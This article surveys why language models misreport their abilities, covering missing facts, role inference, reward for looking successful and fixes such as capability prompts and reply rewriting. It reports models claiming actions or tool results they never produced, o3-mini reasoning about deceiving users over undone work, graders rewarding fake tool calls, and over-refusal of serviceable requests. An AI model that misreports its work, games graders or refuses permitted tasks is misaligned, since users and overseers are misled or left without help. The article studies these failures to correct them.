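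Models have similar trouble with their own names. Liang (2025) points out in *The Identity Crisis* that developers often choose a name after training, so the model has to get it from the system prompt. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, received complaints that models misidentified themselves and began adding a default system message with the model's name. Liang's post advertises a testing app and gives no error rates, but OpenRouter evidently thought models made this mistake partly because they hadn't been told their names.

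Missing facts cannot fully explain why models misreport their abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol had no more information than the small models that Tang and colleagues tested, yet it failed far less often without tools. Stating the facts roughly halved the small models' failures when they had no tools, but made almost no difference when they had a scheduler. A model that lacks the facts can also say so, and the lack of facts doesn't explain why it usually doesn't.

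### Text about people and older systems

Until recently, the phrase "I'll remember that" was almost always written by humans, who have memories. A model trained on human text will probably claim human abilities it lacks, as Gemini did when it described reading its poem aloud. Text about older chatbots will probably make a model deny abilities that newer chatbots have. For example, a model trained mainly on text from 2023 is likely to deny that chatbots can remember past sessions, because ChatGPT gained that feature only in 2024.

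The clearest evidence that models pick up descriptions of other systems is that some name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models did this, most often naming OpenAI. They may have learned this from web pages about ChatGPT or from ChatGPT conversations in their training data. But *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), which records a model called Spark identifying itself as ChatGPT, also raises the possibility that some products secretly run another company's model. In that case, the chatbot's answer would be correct despite the product's label. Many of the providers have denied this without giving substantial evidence.

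A model that gets its own name wrong is not necessarily wrong about its abilities. The pattern of errors also fits poorly with the idea that models learn to make false promises from text about people. People set reminders as readily as they remember things, so such text should lead models to promise both. Yet without tools, the small models failed far more often on memory requests than on reminder requests. Later training has probably taught them to decline reminder requests but not memory requests.

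### Stock denials

In ChatGPT's first year, its replies often began with "As an AI language model, I cannot". That sentence most likely came from post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, dating from December 2022 to January 2024. About 7% of the turns they labelled were statements of what ChatGPT could not do.

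That figure does not measure the rate of false denials, because it includes refusals on policy grounds and many statements that were probably true, since early versions of ChatGPT could not browse the web. Some of the examples do seem formulaic, however. One student pasted in the job-interview question "why are you qualified for the position", and ChatGPT replied that as an AI language model it had no personal qualifications. When the student instead asked "how can i answer" the question, ChatGPT supplied an outline and then a sample answer, so it had been able to do the task all along and only the wording had changed. When asked to interpret the theme of racism in a story, ChatGPT began, "As an AI language model, I cannot be completely certain", though being an AI had little to do with that uncertainty.

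If denials are a habit, models that decline many requests when they have no tools should keep declining when they have them. Tang and colleagues' results fit this. Gemma and Qwen3.5 declined more than half of all requests without tools. With a scheduler, they still declined 9.3% and 15.0% of the requests it could serve. Llama and Ministral 3 declined far fewer requests without tools, and with a scheduler they wrongly declined only 0.5% and about 3%. These are only four models, but they seem to differ in their general tendency to decline, which the criterion c measures.

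The habit is not inevitable. GPT-6.1 Sol turned down most requests when it had no tools, but when it had a scheduler, it turned down none of the requests it could serve. Stock denials cannot explain why models promise things they cannot do, so they account for at most one of the two kinds of misreport. They may explain the denial in the developer's log.

### A role that calls for action

Lee (2026) studied what happens when an operator gives a model a job but does not tell it what it can do (*Protective Capacity Hallucination*). The system prompt made the model an assistant at a place such as a water park, bar or library, and gave it no tools. A message then described an injury or a dispute. Lee counted replies in which the model presented itself as taking, or able to take, an action it could not take, such as calling the police. Lee ran 100 sessions for each combination of 17 scenarios and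 eight models.

The results depended heavily on how the scenario was presented. In the bar scenario, a customer had a cut forehead after being hit with a bottle. When the customer alone described this, five of the eight models claimed an impossible action in at most one of 100 sessions. When the customer and the alleged attacker argued in front of the assistant, seven models did so in at least 98 sessions, and GPT-5.6 in 61.

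Lee proposes that the model infers its abilities from its role. A real bar assistant could call security, so the model writes that it is calling security. Training has also taught it to help people in distress, but except for certain well-known dangers, such as violence between partners, it has not learned what to do when it cannot act. When one person described being hurt by a partner, none of the eight models claimed an impossible action in any session, and each gave a crisis hotline in at least 76 of 100 sessions. If Lee is right, training models to be more helpful will produce more false claims wherever they have not learned an honest alternative.

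This account fits the data, but Lee did not test it directly. Every scenario assigned a role, so Lee could not isolate the role's effect. No scenario stated the assistant's limits. Each scenario had only one wording, and the versions with several speakers also included instructions about the format of the reply. The scoring was also strict, counting "Do you want me to call the staff?" as a false claim because the assistant had no way to call anyone.

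A role can also reduce how often a model makes false promises. In the setup with no tools, Tang and colleagues' customer-support agent failed on 30.6% of requests and their generic assistant on 45.9%. They suggest that a support role comes with a script for saying no. But promises that a colleague would act made up 27.3% of the support agent's commitments, compared with 1.3% of the generic assistant's. The role changed which abilities the model claimed, as Lee's account predicts.

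### Is the model just playing along?

One of the models in Lee's study, working as a flight attendant's assistant, wrote, "I'm going to gently fan your arm with my hand". It may have been continuing the scene the operator had set rather than describing its abilities.

Grok 4.5's results give this reading some support. In the flight scenario, the model made no impossible claims in 100 sessions when only a passenger with a burn wrote to it. When a crew member was also speaking, it claimed to give physical care, such as applying a cold compress, in all 100 sessions. Lee treats this as deliberate simulation and separates it from the other models' errors. But Lee had only the model's replies as evidence, and they don't establish that the simulation was deliberate.

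Lee's general answer to the objection is that a role sets the style of a reply but does not justify claims of physical action. This is a sensible rule for grading, because "You are an assistant for a water park" is an ordinary instruction for a commercial chatbot, and an injured visitor would believe the reply. But the rule does not explain why the model gave that reply, which the operator needs to know to fix it.

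A tester could keep the role and add a line to the system prompt: "You are a text program and cannot touch or contact anyone." A model that inferred its abilities from its role should then stop saying it does these things, while a model that is following a fiction should carry on, because a fictional attendant can fan an arm regardless of what the software can do. The added line might also discourage storytelling, so the tester needs a comparison in which the same line appears and the user says "Let's act out a scene." In that comparison, the model should carry on under either explanation.

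The passenger could also step out of the scene and ask, "Has anyone really been told about my burn?" If the model repeats its claim, that is evidence against the fiction reading. A retraction would be weaker evidence for it, because the question might have made the model reconsider. The tester could also connect a tool that alerts the crew. A model that writes "I'm alerting them now" without calling the tool may be narrating, but models also leave out tool calls when there is no fiction. The tester would have to check whether the model leaves them out more often with the role than without it.

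### Rewards for guessing and for looking successful

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance, whenever the guess has any chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to build models that guess, because developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, lists ten popular tests, of which nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

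A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns

p − L(1 − p)

on average. This is above 0 only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues also gave four leading models a safeguard that withheld an answer if two attempts disagreed. It reduced wrong answers from every model, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

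This argument applies less well to affordances. A model that invents the number of yesterday's orders will almost certainly get it wrong, so p is close to 0 and guessing adds almost nothing to its score. Inventing an answer could still raise the score if the grader cannot detect it. A grader that sees only the reply may give full marks to "I ran the tests and they passed" and none to "I can't run tests here". Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* conjectures that something similar happened to o3, an OpenAI model that claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. If the training software sometimes accepted a fake tool call as real, the model would have learned to produce more of them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the training records.

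Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, come closer to a direct test, because they did the training themselves. They wrote requests that needed one of 296 tools and gave the model no tools at all. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool or its output in 34.8% of replies. They then rewarded it for success on tool-use tasks, in one version with a written reasoning step before each action and in another without:

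| Version of the model | Made up tool use | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 0.45 |

The model's ability to follow instructions barely changed, so the training had not simply damaged it. Rewarding correct answers to school maths problems, with no tools involved, also made invented tool use more common.

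Yin and colleagues attribute the increase in invented tools mainly to reasoning. But in their table, the version that reasoned also learned much more from its rewards, and this extra learning may have caused the increase. Turning on reasoning in a finished model, Qwen3-8B, raised the rate of invented tools only from 4.1% to 5.4%, which could be chance. Many of the requests also named the missing tool ("Please use the get_restaurant_address tool"), which encourages the model to assume the tool exists.

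Reward is probably part of the reason models falsely claim abilities. This fits the comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, in which the model more willing to attempt an answer made up more tool results. But GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate shows that reward-based training does not have to lead to frequent false claims. Reward could also explain false denials if graders preferred caution, so we can use it to make firm predictions only if we know what the graders rewarded.

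### Information that never reaches the answer

Sometimes a model has the facts but its reply contradicts them. The assistant in the developer's log denied having any memory even though its context contained retrieved memories, and quantized models carried internal traces of their precision that did not show in their answers. A model's reply can also contradict its instructions. Yin and colleagues told their trained model not to use tools it had not been given, but it still made up tool use in 87.5% of replies.

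Yin and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to tell correct replies from invented ones. Using activity from the later layers, it was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence that the model detected that the tool was missing, and the activity may reflect only which reply the model was about to write.

A model's written reasoning can be more revealing than its answer. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out a long algorithm exactly as written. They report that its reasoning often showed an intention to deceive the user about having done the work. In such cases, the reasoning included the fact that the model had not done the work, but the answer left it out.

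Evidence also suggests that models have usable information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, although being unsure of an answer is different from lacking a tool.

The explanation that the information did not reach the answer identifies where a failure occurred, but not what caused it. The cause could be a stock phrase, a reward for looking successful, a role, or the position of the notes in a long context. This explanation therefore works best as a first step. Once a tester has established that the information was available to the model, they can compare the other explanations for why the model did not use it.

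### Does "confabulation" explain anything?

Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient reports sincerely, such as the patient LM's account of walking around the ward. Lee extends the term by analogy to models that describe actions they never took. Used this way, the word describes the behavior but doesn't explain its cause, and we can't predict anything more from "the model confabulated the email" than from "the model made up the email".

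A narrower definition of confabulation does make predictions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as arbitrary, or inconsistent with one another across repeated answers to the same question. If a tester asks 20 times how many orders came in yesterday and the assistant reports 1,482, then 970, then 2,300, it is confabulating in this sense.

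By the same definition, many false claims of ability are not confabulations. In Lee's restaurant scenario with several speakers, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed an impossible action in all 100 sessions. The details may have varied, but an error this consistent suggests a systematic cause, such as a role or a learned habit. One reply can contain both kinds of error. "I checked the database, and there were 1,482" combines a claim of access, which may recur every time, with a number that probably varies.

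### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the explanations predict that a particular change will move the errors:

| What the tester changes | Result to look for | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| States the facts about memory and tools | Errors disappear | The model lacked the facts |
| Trains copies of a model on text about different systems | Each copy describes the system it read about | Descriptions come from training text |
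| Words the same request in many ways | Denials cluster around certain wordings | Stock denials |
| Keeps the role and changes the stated limits | Claims follow the limits | The model was inferring abilities from its role |
| Trains copies with different graders | Only the copy whose grader cannot see the logs makes more false claims | Rewards for looking successful |
| Moves or renames the block of retrieved notes | Denials become rarer | The information was there but unused |

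Telling a model the facts about its abilities needs a control, because "You have no memory" might only make it more cautious. The tester should also run trials where the prompt says that memory is on. If the model only lacked the facts, it should make more promises when told that memory is on, as clearly as it makes fewer when told that it has none.

The experiment with graders is the most expensive and probably the most informative. Two copies of a model would train on the same tasks, some of which need a missing tool. The first copy's grader would see only the final reply, while the second's would also see the log of tool calls. If the first copy made up more results than the second, the difference could only have come from the grading.

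A simpler version needs no training. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test will score its answers, and the same can be done for promises. Under the stated rules, a kept promise might earn 1 point, a broken one lose 3, and a conditional reply such as "if memory is on, I can keep this" earn 0. If a model that usually promises to remember switches to the conditional reply under these rules, it had been guessing and could tell that it was. If it still promises, either it overestimates its chance of keeping the promise or the scoring rules are another piece of information that does not affect its answer.

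## Training models to describe themselves correctly

Developers who want a model to describe itself more accurately can teach it fixed facts about itself, such as which company made it. They can also teach it to work out from the context what its current setup lets it do, and to admit when the context doesn't settle the question. A fact is safe to train in if it would stay true after another company put the same weights into a different product. If OpenAI trained the model, "OpenAI trained me" would stay true, but "I can't remember past chats" could become false because the new product might add memory.

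### The day the operator switches memory on

Suppose a developer supplies a model for a chat page with no memory store. Users complain that it promises to remember things, so the developer fine-tunes it on thousands of conversations in which it replies "I can't remember past chats." In 100 test sessions afterward, the model makes no false promises, so F = 0.

Six months later, the operator switches memory on. The weights have not changed, so the model still denies having memory, and H = 0. The model tells a user with a shellfish allergy to mention it again next time, although the allergy is already saved in memory. Another user believes the denial and describes a medical problem they would rather not have on record.

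The developer could reverse the training examples, but then the model would be wrong for everyone who has memory switched off. It would be better to train on several setups:

| What the context states | Reply to reward |
|---|---|
| Memory is on | "I can keep this for next time." |
| Memory is off | "Memory is off, so I can't keep this." |
| Nothing about memory | "I can't tell whether memory is on. Your settings will show you." |

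The operator's software must keep the line about memory up to date, but switching memory on then requires no new training.

Half of the training examples should have memory on and half should have it off. Otherwise, a model could do well by always giving the more common answer, as it could on an unbalanced test.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model would break this rule if it made a false claim about its actions or a confident promise based on a guess.

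The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Newsroom America describes this guidance as being about using memories to understand what people want. A model could follow it well and still misinform users about what the system remembers.

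An earlier version, from October 2025, addressed abilities more directly. In it, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where the truth might surprise a user. A model that could not carry out an instruction was supposed to say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions. A system or developer message would list the available tools, so OpenAI expected its models to learn about their tools from the context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so these expectations probably still apply.

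The 2025 version also let operators override honesty about the model itself. In one example, a company tells a chatbot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." A model that follows such instructions can give a false self-report even when it has the correct information, so a tester who finds one should read the system prompt before blaming the training.

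Writing a rule does not ensure that models follow it. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their own developers' rules, reports significant gaps. It cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

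Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether training can improve self-reports. By "self-modeling" they mean a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour. Their benchmark has nine tasks:

| Question for the model | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Will this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Probability |
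| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | Multiple choice |
| Which part of the prompt, if removed, would affect your output most? | Multiple choice |
| Can you write an edit that would change your answer? | Text |
| What will you write in reply to this prompt? | Text |
| How likely are you to answer this correctly? | Probability |
| How confident were you in your answer to this prompt? | Probability |
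| How likely is a certain feature to appear in your output? | Probability |

The researchers score most answers by running the model and comparing its self-report with what it does. In one item, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a small programming task would call one of a list of built-in functions. Only one of its five attempts called one, so it scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48. In another item, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answers to a maths problem would stay the same when a misleading statement was added. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

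A model can score high without any self-knowledge, as with the model that always denies having memory. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 0.95 on the first task by always answering "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the details of the item, such as always giving the most common answer. The result is the model's skill, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a model that does no better than the rule. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of only 0.147.

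The training examples come from about 100 public datasets, none of which appear in the benchmark. A helper model proposes an edit intended either to change the target model's answer or to leave it the same. The target model then answers the original and edited prompts, and the outcome becomes the label. If the edit does not have the intended effect, the helper revises it or discards the example. For Llama 3.1 8B, this produced between 1,088 and 1,275 examples per task. Zeng and colleagues also made a harder set from long conversations, in which the model must predict how a judge would rate its behaviour after an edit partway through the conversation.

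During reinforcement learning, the model earned 0.5 points for using the required format and up to 1 point for accuracy. A correctly formatted yes-or-no answer therefore earned 1.5 points if it was right and 0.5 if it was wrong.

Training on a mixture of the tasks improved the average skill of all three models trained, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Training on a single task often improved performance on others, but the gains were uneven. For example, training only on the long conversations helped Llama and GPT-OSS but made Qwen3-8B worse. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy correct answers, did not transfer reliably to other tasks, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. This is a reason to be wary of teaching a model about its affordances, such as memory, only by showing it correct sentences about them.

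None of the nine tasks concerns memory, tools or data storage, but the method could be adapted to them. An engineer would connect or disconnect a memory store, ask the model whether it will remember a detail, and then open a new session to check whether it does. The reward would depend on whether the model's answer was right. The labels would need more care than in the original experiment, because a label about memory can become wrong as soon as an operator changes a setting. In the original experiment, the researchers computed most labels once, before training, and found no significant benefit from updating them, since training changed the models' behaviour only slightly.

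It is unclear how much of what the trained models learned was specific to themselves. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the improvement may not come from special access to the model's own decision process. Such access matters less for affordances, which a model has to learn about from the context anyway.

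### Training against invented tool use

An older experiment trained models on something closer to an affordance. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* that tool training usually teaches a model only which tool to call. If none of the tools fits the task, or the user has left out a necessary detail, every call is a mistake. They therefore gave models two more options, ChangeTools for switching to other tools and TalkToUser for asking the user to clarify.

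The researchers took 10,000 tasks, replaced the tools with unsuitable ones in 3,000, removed necessary details from another 3,000 and left 4,000 unchanged. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach models the right response to each. Each model then produced ten attempts per round, and GPT-4o sorted its actions into correct calls, requests for help and faulty calls. The researchers trained the model to prefer correct calls to requests for help, and requests for help to faulty calls.

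Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 958 test tasks, most of which had unsuitable tools or missing details:

| Training | Faulty tool calls | Reliable pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| With the first stage only | 23.4% | 69.6% |
| With preference training only | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| With both stages | 14.6% | 77.2% |

A model that never called a tool would make no faulty calls, so it would do well on the second column alone. To account for this, the last column gives the share of tasks the model passed, minus those where a faulty call affected the result. This score also rose on the unaltered tasks, which the model could complete, so the training does not seem to have caused widespread over-refusal. The improvement partly carried over to APIBench, a separate set of tools. When software searched for suitable tools there, the rate of faulty calls fell from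 9.7–11.7% to 5.5–7.9%.

When Xu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 5,000, the model passed more tasks, but its rate of faulty calls stayed the same or rose slightly. They suggest that the examples included too few tasks that could not be completed. This fits the explanation that models learn to make things up when training rewards only success.

The experiment is limited as evidence about self-reports because it measured faulty calls, which software can often reject, and did not separately count statements like "I checked the database", which a user may believe. The models were also small and are now old. GPT-4o had a rate of only 8.3% without the special training, so newer models may need it less.

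### Rewards for "I can't tell"

Since then, researchers have trained models to recognise questions they cannot answer, mostly with reinforcement learning. *Abstain-R1* (2026) requires a model to decline to guess, then ask a clarifying question or identify the missing information. An answer such as "I can't tell whether memory is on, but your settings will show you" follows the same pattern. These projects deal mainly with questions that leave out information or ask for facts the model doesn't know. No later work appears to reward a model specifically for admitting that it lacks a tool.

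The size of the reward matters. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed reward for abstaining and treats its size as a setting that controls how often the model abstains. Suppose that 80% of users have memory on, a correct promise or denial earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I can't tell" earns r. The average rewards are then:

| Reply | Prompt says nothing | Prompt says memory is on | Prompt says memory is off |
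|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll remember that." | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't remember that." | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| "I can't tell." | r | r | r |

If r is 0.7, the model does best by promising whenever the prompt says nothing, which is wrong for a fifth of users. If r is 1, the model can answer "I can't tell" every time without losing any points, even when the prompt gives the answer. The right reply scores highest in all three columns only if r is between 0.8 and 1. If 95% of users had memory on, r would have to be above 0.95.

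*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward to the difficulty of each question. If a search assistant answers a question correctly with probability p before this training, the reward for declining is 1 − p, so answering has a higher expected reward when p is above one half. The training also penalizes the model for declining too often in a batch of questions, which should limit over-refusal.

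Affordances allow a simpler solution because the developer knows exactly what each training context contains. To avoid rewarding needless hedging, the grader can give "I can't tell" full marks when the context leaves the question open and no marks when the context supplies the answer.

Developers also need to test for over-refusal separately. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model for stopping once its reasoning has identified missing information. It reports how many unanswerable questions the model declines and how accurate its answers to the others remain. For memory, developers should similarly report both H and F.

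### Setups that were not in the training

A model may learn to decline for the wrong reasons. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that rewarding abstention made a model's reasoning much shorter, which suggested that the model partly associated short reasoning with declining successfully. Its method therefore includes a separate reward based on length. A model trained on affordances could learn a similar shortcut, such as promising to remember whenever the word "memory" appears in the system prompt, even in the sentence "This product has no memory."

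Learning to decline one kind of question also may not help with another. *TIAR* (2026) reports F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training with R-Tuning, another method for teaching abstention. An F1 score is high only when a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. The model scored 91.7 out of 100 on questions with no known answer but only 56.0 on questions with a false premise, such as "What time will you phone me?" when the assistant has no telephone.

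In the experiment by Izawa and colleagues, the quantized models learned labels that failed with other quantization methods. Similarly, a model that has learned to look for "Memory is on" may not understand "Persistent notes: enabled" or overlook a tool called save_note. A developer can check for this by keeping some wordings and tool names out of training and measuring H and F on those alone.

A harder test would leave one type of tool out of training. The developer could train a model on memory stores and ticket systems, then test it with and without a scheduler. A model that had learned only to recognise familiar labels would probably either always refuse to set reminders or always promise them, whether or not the scheduler was connected. A model that had learned to check its context for available tools would offer a reminder when the scheduler was connected and explain that it couldn't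 set one when it was not.

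## Disclosures and checks by the surrounding system

A model that has learned to look for "Memory is on" in its context still depends on the operator to put that line there. Suppose the user with the shellfish allergy is writing to a chatbot that has no memory store. The operator could state in the system prompt that the model keeps nothing between sessions. The operator could also use software to check the finished reply and have "I'll remember that" rewritten before the user sees it, or display "This chatbot doesn't remember past chats" on the chat page, which would be true whatever the model wrote.

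Each method can fail at a different point. The model may fail to follow its prompt, the checker may miss the promise, and the user may not read the notice.

### Three fixes for empty commitments

Tang and colleagues tested two kinds of system prompt and one kind of check on their four small models.

The easiest fix was to give the model a short paragraph of facts. When the model had no tools, the paragraph stated that the model ran only when the user wrote, could not act between messages, did not remember past conversations and could not contact anyone. It gave no advice about how to reply.

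The next fix, a "capability card", turned the facts into instructions. If the model had a scheduler, its instructions were to call the right tool immediately when the user wanted something done later, and never to promise an action it had not scheduled.

In the last fix, the researchers ran their checker on every finished reply. If the checker flagged a failure, the model that had written the reply rewrote it. The new version had to drop the promise or false claim, explain what the assistant could not do and tell the user how to get the result another way. The models rewrote 29.2% of their replies across the five setups.

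| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts in the prompt | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Stating the facts cut failures by 20.9 percentage points when the models had no tools, mostly because they honestly declined instead, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

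The card cut failures by 40.6 points with no tools, but only by 4.4 points with a scheduler, where it also raised over-refusal by 8.8 points. The two scheduler percentages have different denominators because the scheduler could serve only 193 of the 293 requests. With the scheduler, the card removed about 52 failures and added about 68 refusals of requests that the assistant could have served. An operator might still accept this, because a user who reads "I can't set reminders" can set an alarm instead, while a user who is falsely promised a reminder may miss the appointment.

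Checking and rewriting cut failures by 42.5 points with no tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler. With the scheduler, this meant about 147 fewer failures and about 6 more over-refusals.

Memory requests remained the hardest. Across the generic assistant and the support agent with no tools, the models failed on 82% of these requests without a fix, 56% with the facts, 28% with the card and 14% after rewriting. The wording may explain part of the difference between the facts and the card. The facts included "You do not remember past conversations", which is about the past, so the model has to infer that a later session will not remember this one. The card stated directly that the assistant could not remember anything for a later conversation. An operator could test this more direct wording without adding the card's other instructions.

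GPT-6.1 Sol needed less help. Stating the facts reduced its failure rate with no tools from 4.4% to 1.7%.

### Why the tool call is still missing

None of the fixes reliably made a model call a scheduler it had. The paragraph of facts listed the scheduling tools but contained no instruction to use them. Unanchored promises became 6.4 points more common, although this could be chance.

The card did include an instruction to call the tool, but the rate of unanchored promises hardly changed. A model can follow the instruction "never promise a later action you have not scheduled" either by scheduling the action or by declining the request, and the rise in over-refusal suggests that the small models often declined.

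Rewriting changes a reply's text but not its tool calls, so it can't complete a task the assistant failed to do. "I'll remind you at 9" might become "I haven't set a reminder, but you can set one on your phone." This is accurate, but the user has to do a job the scheduler could have done. In the setup with a memory tool, rewriting also raised over-refusal from zero to 5% of memory requests, or about 10 of 200. In some of these replies, it probably replaced a false claim that the assistant had saved a note with a false denial that it could save one.

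Tang and colleagues conclude that the model would have to change. That may be too pessimistic, because software could return the flagged reply to the model while its tools were still available and prompt it to make the missing call. The checker already extracts the promised action and its time, so software could also create the reminder itself. It should ask the user first, since a false alarm would otherwise create an unwanted reminder. Tang and colleagues tested neither design.

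### When the checker is wrong

If the 69% precision from the human labels held throughout, about 500 of the 1,711 rewritten replies needed no change.

These errors affect the results for rewriting more than those for the other fixes. The same judge model decided which replies needed rewriting and scored the new versions, so any failure it could not detect was neither rewritten nor counted. Some of the 42.5-point improvement may also have come from rewriting good replies that the judge had wrongly counted as failures. Rewriting probably works best of the three, but the true failure rate after rewriting is likely higher than the measured 3.4%.

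False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where real promises are rare. Most flags in the old WildChat logs were false alarms, so a guard that acted on every flag might, for example, rewrite a butler's promise in a story the user had asked for.

The checker is also expensive. In the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol read each reply at least twice. A company that chose an 8-billion-parameter model to save money would be paying for a much larger model to supervise it, and might do better to let the larger model write the replies. A software filter could reduce the cost by sending the checker only the replies that contain wording such as "I'll" or "saved", which made up 13% of the WildChat sample. Tang and colleagues estimate that this filter would miss about one in seven of the replies with flagged promises.

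### What published system prompts tell the model

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see some of the information the model receives about its setup. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompt in English, gives the version of 9 November. It lists memory and searching past chats among the features that users can switch on or off, but does not show whether they are on. A model with only this text should make its reply to the shellfish user conditional on whether they are on.

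The prompt does better on some other errors. It warns that a message may refer to a file the user forgot to upload, which is the kind of mistake Anthropic's missing-reference test measures. It also tells the model that its product knowledge may be out of date, and instructs it to answer account questions by saying it doesn't know and linking to the support site. For questions about data storage, this is close to "I can't see that, but here is where to look."

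The published text is incomplete, however. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions used in other chats. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes an answer in which Claude Fable 5.1 described extra blocks of text that depend on what is enabled for the session, including notes about memory and tools for past chats. If this description is right, the model may have the information that the published prompt leaves out. The evidence is another self-report, although a model is better able to describe text in its context than a setting it cannot see.

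Claude may also have tools that its context does not describe. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) highlights a rule from April 2026 that Claude must run a tool search before concluding that it lacks access to something, such as a calendar or past conversations. The November version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), warns that "the visible tool list is partial". This rule is meant to prevent false denials, whereas the capability card was meant mainly to prevent false claims. Because of it, the absence of a tool description is no longer good evidence that the tool is missing. For developers whose agents use tool search, Anthropic suggests listing the available categories of tools in the system prompt. A catalogue can hold up to 10,000 tools, far too many to describe in full.

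A system prompt can also be wrong or out of date. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) records that in May 2025, Claude's prompt told the model to tell dissatisfied users that it could not "retain or learn from the current conversation". If that line had stayed in the prompt after Anthropic began adding memory in September, Claude would have denied an ability it had. The November 2026 prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 do not contain the line.

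A published prompt may differ from the one in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok partly on a line in the system prompt. Willison found that the line had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, which the company updated by hand. Generating both the prompt and the public copy automatically would prevent such mismatches.

### Notices and memory pages

Claude, like Microsoft's Copilot, can notify users when it saves something. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that Claude does this for sensitive topics if the user has chosen to include them in memory. A user who has opted in can therefore check whether Claude has saved a shellfish allergy.

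ChatGPT may also show a "Sources" list below a reply, with links to the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. If ChatGPT denied knowing about a user's course while listing last week's chat about it, the user could see the contradiction. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the reply.

Users can look at memory pages at any time, but the assistant may still have access to a fact when the page is empty. Anthropic tells users that they can see everything Claude remembers and edit or delete it. If a user turns memory off for a single chat, nothing from that chat goes into memory, but Anthropic notes that Claude can still find the chat when it searches past chats.

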